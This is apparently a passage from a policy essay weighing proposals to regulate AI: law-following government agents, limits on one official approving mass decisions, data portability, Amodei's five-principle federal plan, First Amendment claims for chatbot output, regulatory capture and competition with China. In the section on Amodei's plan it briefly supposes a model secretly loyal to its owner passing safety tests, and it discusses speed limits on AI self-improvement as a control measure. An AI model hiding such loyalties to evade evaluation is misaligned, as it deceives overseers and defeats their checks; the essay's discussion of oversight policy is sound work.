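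A legislature could make refusing plainly unlawful orders a condition of government contracts for AI agents. Before an agency used an agent to send eviction notices, for example, inspectors would check that it refused to send plainly unlawful ones. The rule would also protect suppliers. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because of the limits trained into Claude. If the law required certain refusals, officials could hardly treat them as a sign of unreliability.

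Lawyers often disagree about what is lawful, and an agent that refused every doubtful order would be useless. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore concentrate on core parts of the law, such as constitutional and criminal law. That focus might not cover an eviction notice that broke only a housing regulation. A law-following agent also offers no protection when a government changes the law first, or when the law has a gap, as Anthropic believed it did on mass surveillance.

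Legislators could also require governments to keep people in certain jobs instead of replacing them with AI. If a clerk needs five minutes to check an eviction notice, ten thousand notices take about 830 hours, a week's work for 21 clerks, and any of them can object. But if one official may approve all ten thousand in an afternoon, each notice gets less than two seconds. A rule that only required a human signature would allow this, so the law would also have to limit how many decisions one person can approve.

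Abiri cites a 2024 White House memo requiring federal agencies to monitor AI that affects people's rights and to offer human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. The Trump administration replaced it with its own in 2025. A president could weaken such rules without asking Congress, but a statute would be harder to remove.

Sanders and Schneier propose data portability for ordinary users. Someone who has spent years telling a chatbot about their work and health loses that history when they switch to a competitor. A legal right to move the history would make it easier to leave a company that slanted its chatbot's answers. The transfer would have to be secure, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Monteiro doubts that individual choice achieves much unless users can also make decisions together. A right to move data would also do nothing for a courier or a tenant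 affected by an AI system they never chose.

### Amodei's plan

The most detailed recent proposal comes from Amodei (2026), the head of an AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and instead sets out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026) describes these principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

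1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside groups test the models. The government can block a public release, and also internal training or use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. A much stronger model might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one.
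5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei's principles would apply to internal use, which most current rules barely cover. If the firm with a million agents had trained a frontier model, it would have to assess the model's risks before using it. Embedded evaluators could also replace some of the witnesses a company loses when AI does its staff's work. But the tests would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, so a model secretly loyal to its owner might pass unless Congress added a test for such loyalties.

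Anthropic has begun following parts of the plan on its own. It waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving future ones, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei argues that voluntary steps are not enough, because one company that ignores them could endanger the public. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but one policy professor quoted by Stanton expects President Trump to veto anything they pass.

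### AI output as protected speech

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. Barthold relies first on the public's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that had the post office withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the recipient asked for it. Barthold reasons that if Americans may read what a foreign government writes, they may also read what a language model writes. Barthold also relies on the company's right to editorial control, which the Court recognized for platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice*, and counts choosing training data and deciding what a chatbot refuses as editorial choices.

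Barthold worries that a government could rewrite chatbots' answers as the Soviet Union rewrote its history books, but faster and without anyone noticing. That is a good reason to distrust any law that defines what counts as a fair answer.

At least one court has been skeptical that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. A mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot, and the company invoked the First Amendment. In 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

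Barthold's argument, even if correct, covers only part of what AI does. A chatbot's opinion about a candidate is close to a newspaper editorial. An agent that closes a courier's account or moves money also produces text along the way, but a law can forbid the act regardless of what the text expresses. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, for example, even though fraud also consists of words.

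Some duties to publish information are more open to free-speech objections than others. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to speak about controversial subjects. Requiring a company to report that its model helped someone break into a computer system is less open to that objection than requiring it to report on the model's political bias. Courts may therefore accept mandatory incident reports and safety audits more readily than the disclosures that would help voters most, such as those about political bias.

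### Rules that favor large companies

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. The term reflects a suspicion that large companies ask for regulation because their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. If audits and legal advice cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10 percent for one earning $50 million. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation before for supporting regulation.

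Revenue thresholds address much of this objection because they exempt small companies from the most expensive duties. But the exemption also covers small companies with dangerous models, so protecting competition this way reduces safety. A cap on the best models might help smaller rivals, who could catch up while the leaders waited.

OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind careless ones. It says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position. The argument is sensible, but a company that wanted its rivals to slow down would also make it. The details of a law are better evidence of its effects than the motives of its supporters. Incident reports cost companies little and are unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. A government power to block releases deserves more suspicion, because it could end the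 publication of strong open-weight models.

### Governments with new powers

A government can use its power to block dangerous models against a company that has annoyed it. Some critics think this happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. Amodei's plan would give officials explicit power to stop both releases and internal work.

Amodei wants that power to follow a defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The government already uses export controls and informal requests to influence AI companies. Such a law could be an improvement if companies received written reasons and could appeal to a court, though it would be a risk if the government otherwise left them alone. Monteiro adds that when private power is concentrated, officials have a reason to bargain with the few people who hold it. The government can therefore influence AI companies' decisions even without regulating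 them.

But courts can be slow or deferential, and the two that heard Anthropic's cases disagreed. Dividing the power among several bodies would make it harder to abuse. An independent group could run the tests and publish the results, an agency could decide whether to block a model, and a judge could review the decision within days. Duties that give nobody a veto, such as incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, carry the least risk of abuse.

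### Regulating too early

Lawmakers may misjudge a new technology when they write rules for it, as the Digital Services Act's awkward fit with ChatGPT shows. Barthold compares the alarm over chatbots to earlier alarms over dime novels, comic books and video games, and most of those now look silly. The earlier alarms were about what people read or watched, so the comparison has little bearing on AI agents that replace clerks.

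The opposite risk is that the law never catches up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem: a technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects, and by the time they do, they depend on it.

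Legislators can reduce this problem by asking for information first and letting officials update the numbers. SB 53 does both, since it mainly requires disclosure and has a state department recommend changes to its definitions every year. Congress could also give a law an expiry date, but a company that would profit from the expiry would have reason to lobby against renewal.

### Competition with China

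Any rule that slows American developers could help Chinese ones. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is nearly as long as the three-month lead that the best public closed models have over China's best open-weight model. The comparison overstates the risk, because American companies have stronger, unreleased models. During the wait, a company could also sell its new model and keep doing research with older ones.

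Amodei's answer is to slow China too, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centers, protecting model weights from theft and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. This might preserve the lead, but it depends on enforcement, and it gives China a reason to build its own chips faster.

The objection that the United States must stay ahead of China matters most for speed limits and perplexity caps. A rule that government agents must refuse plainly criminal orders, or that users can take their data to another chatbot, would hardly slow the training of a new model. Congress could adopt either rule even if it decided that staying ahead mattered more than slowing down.
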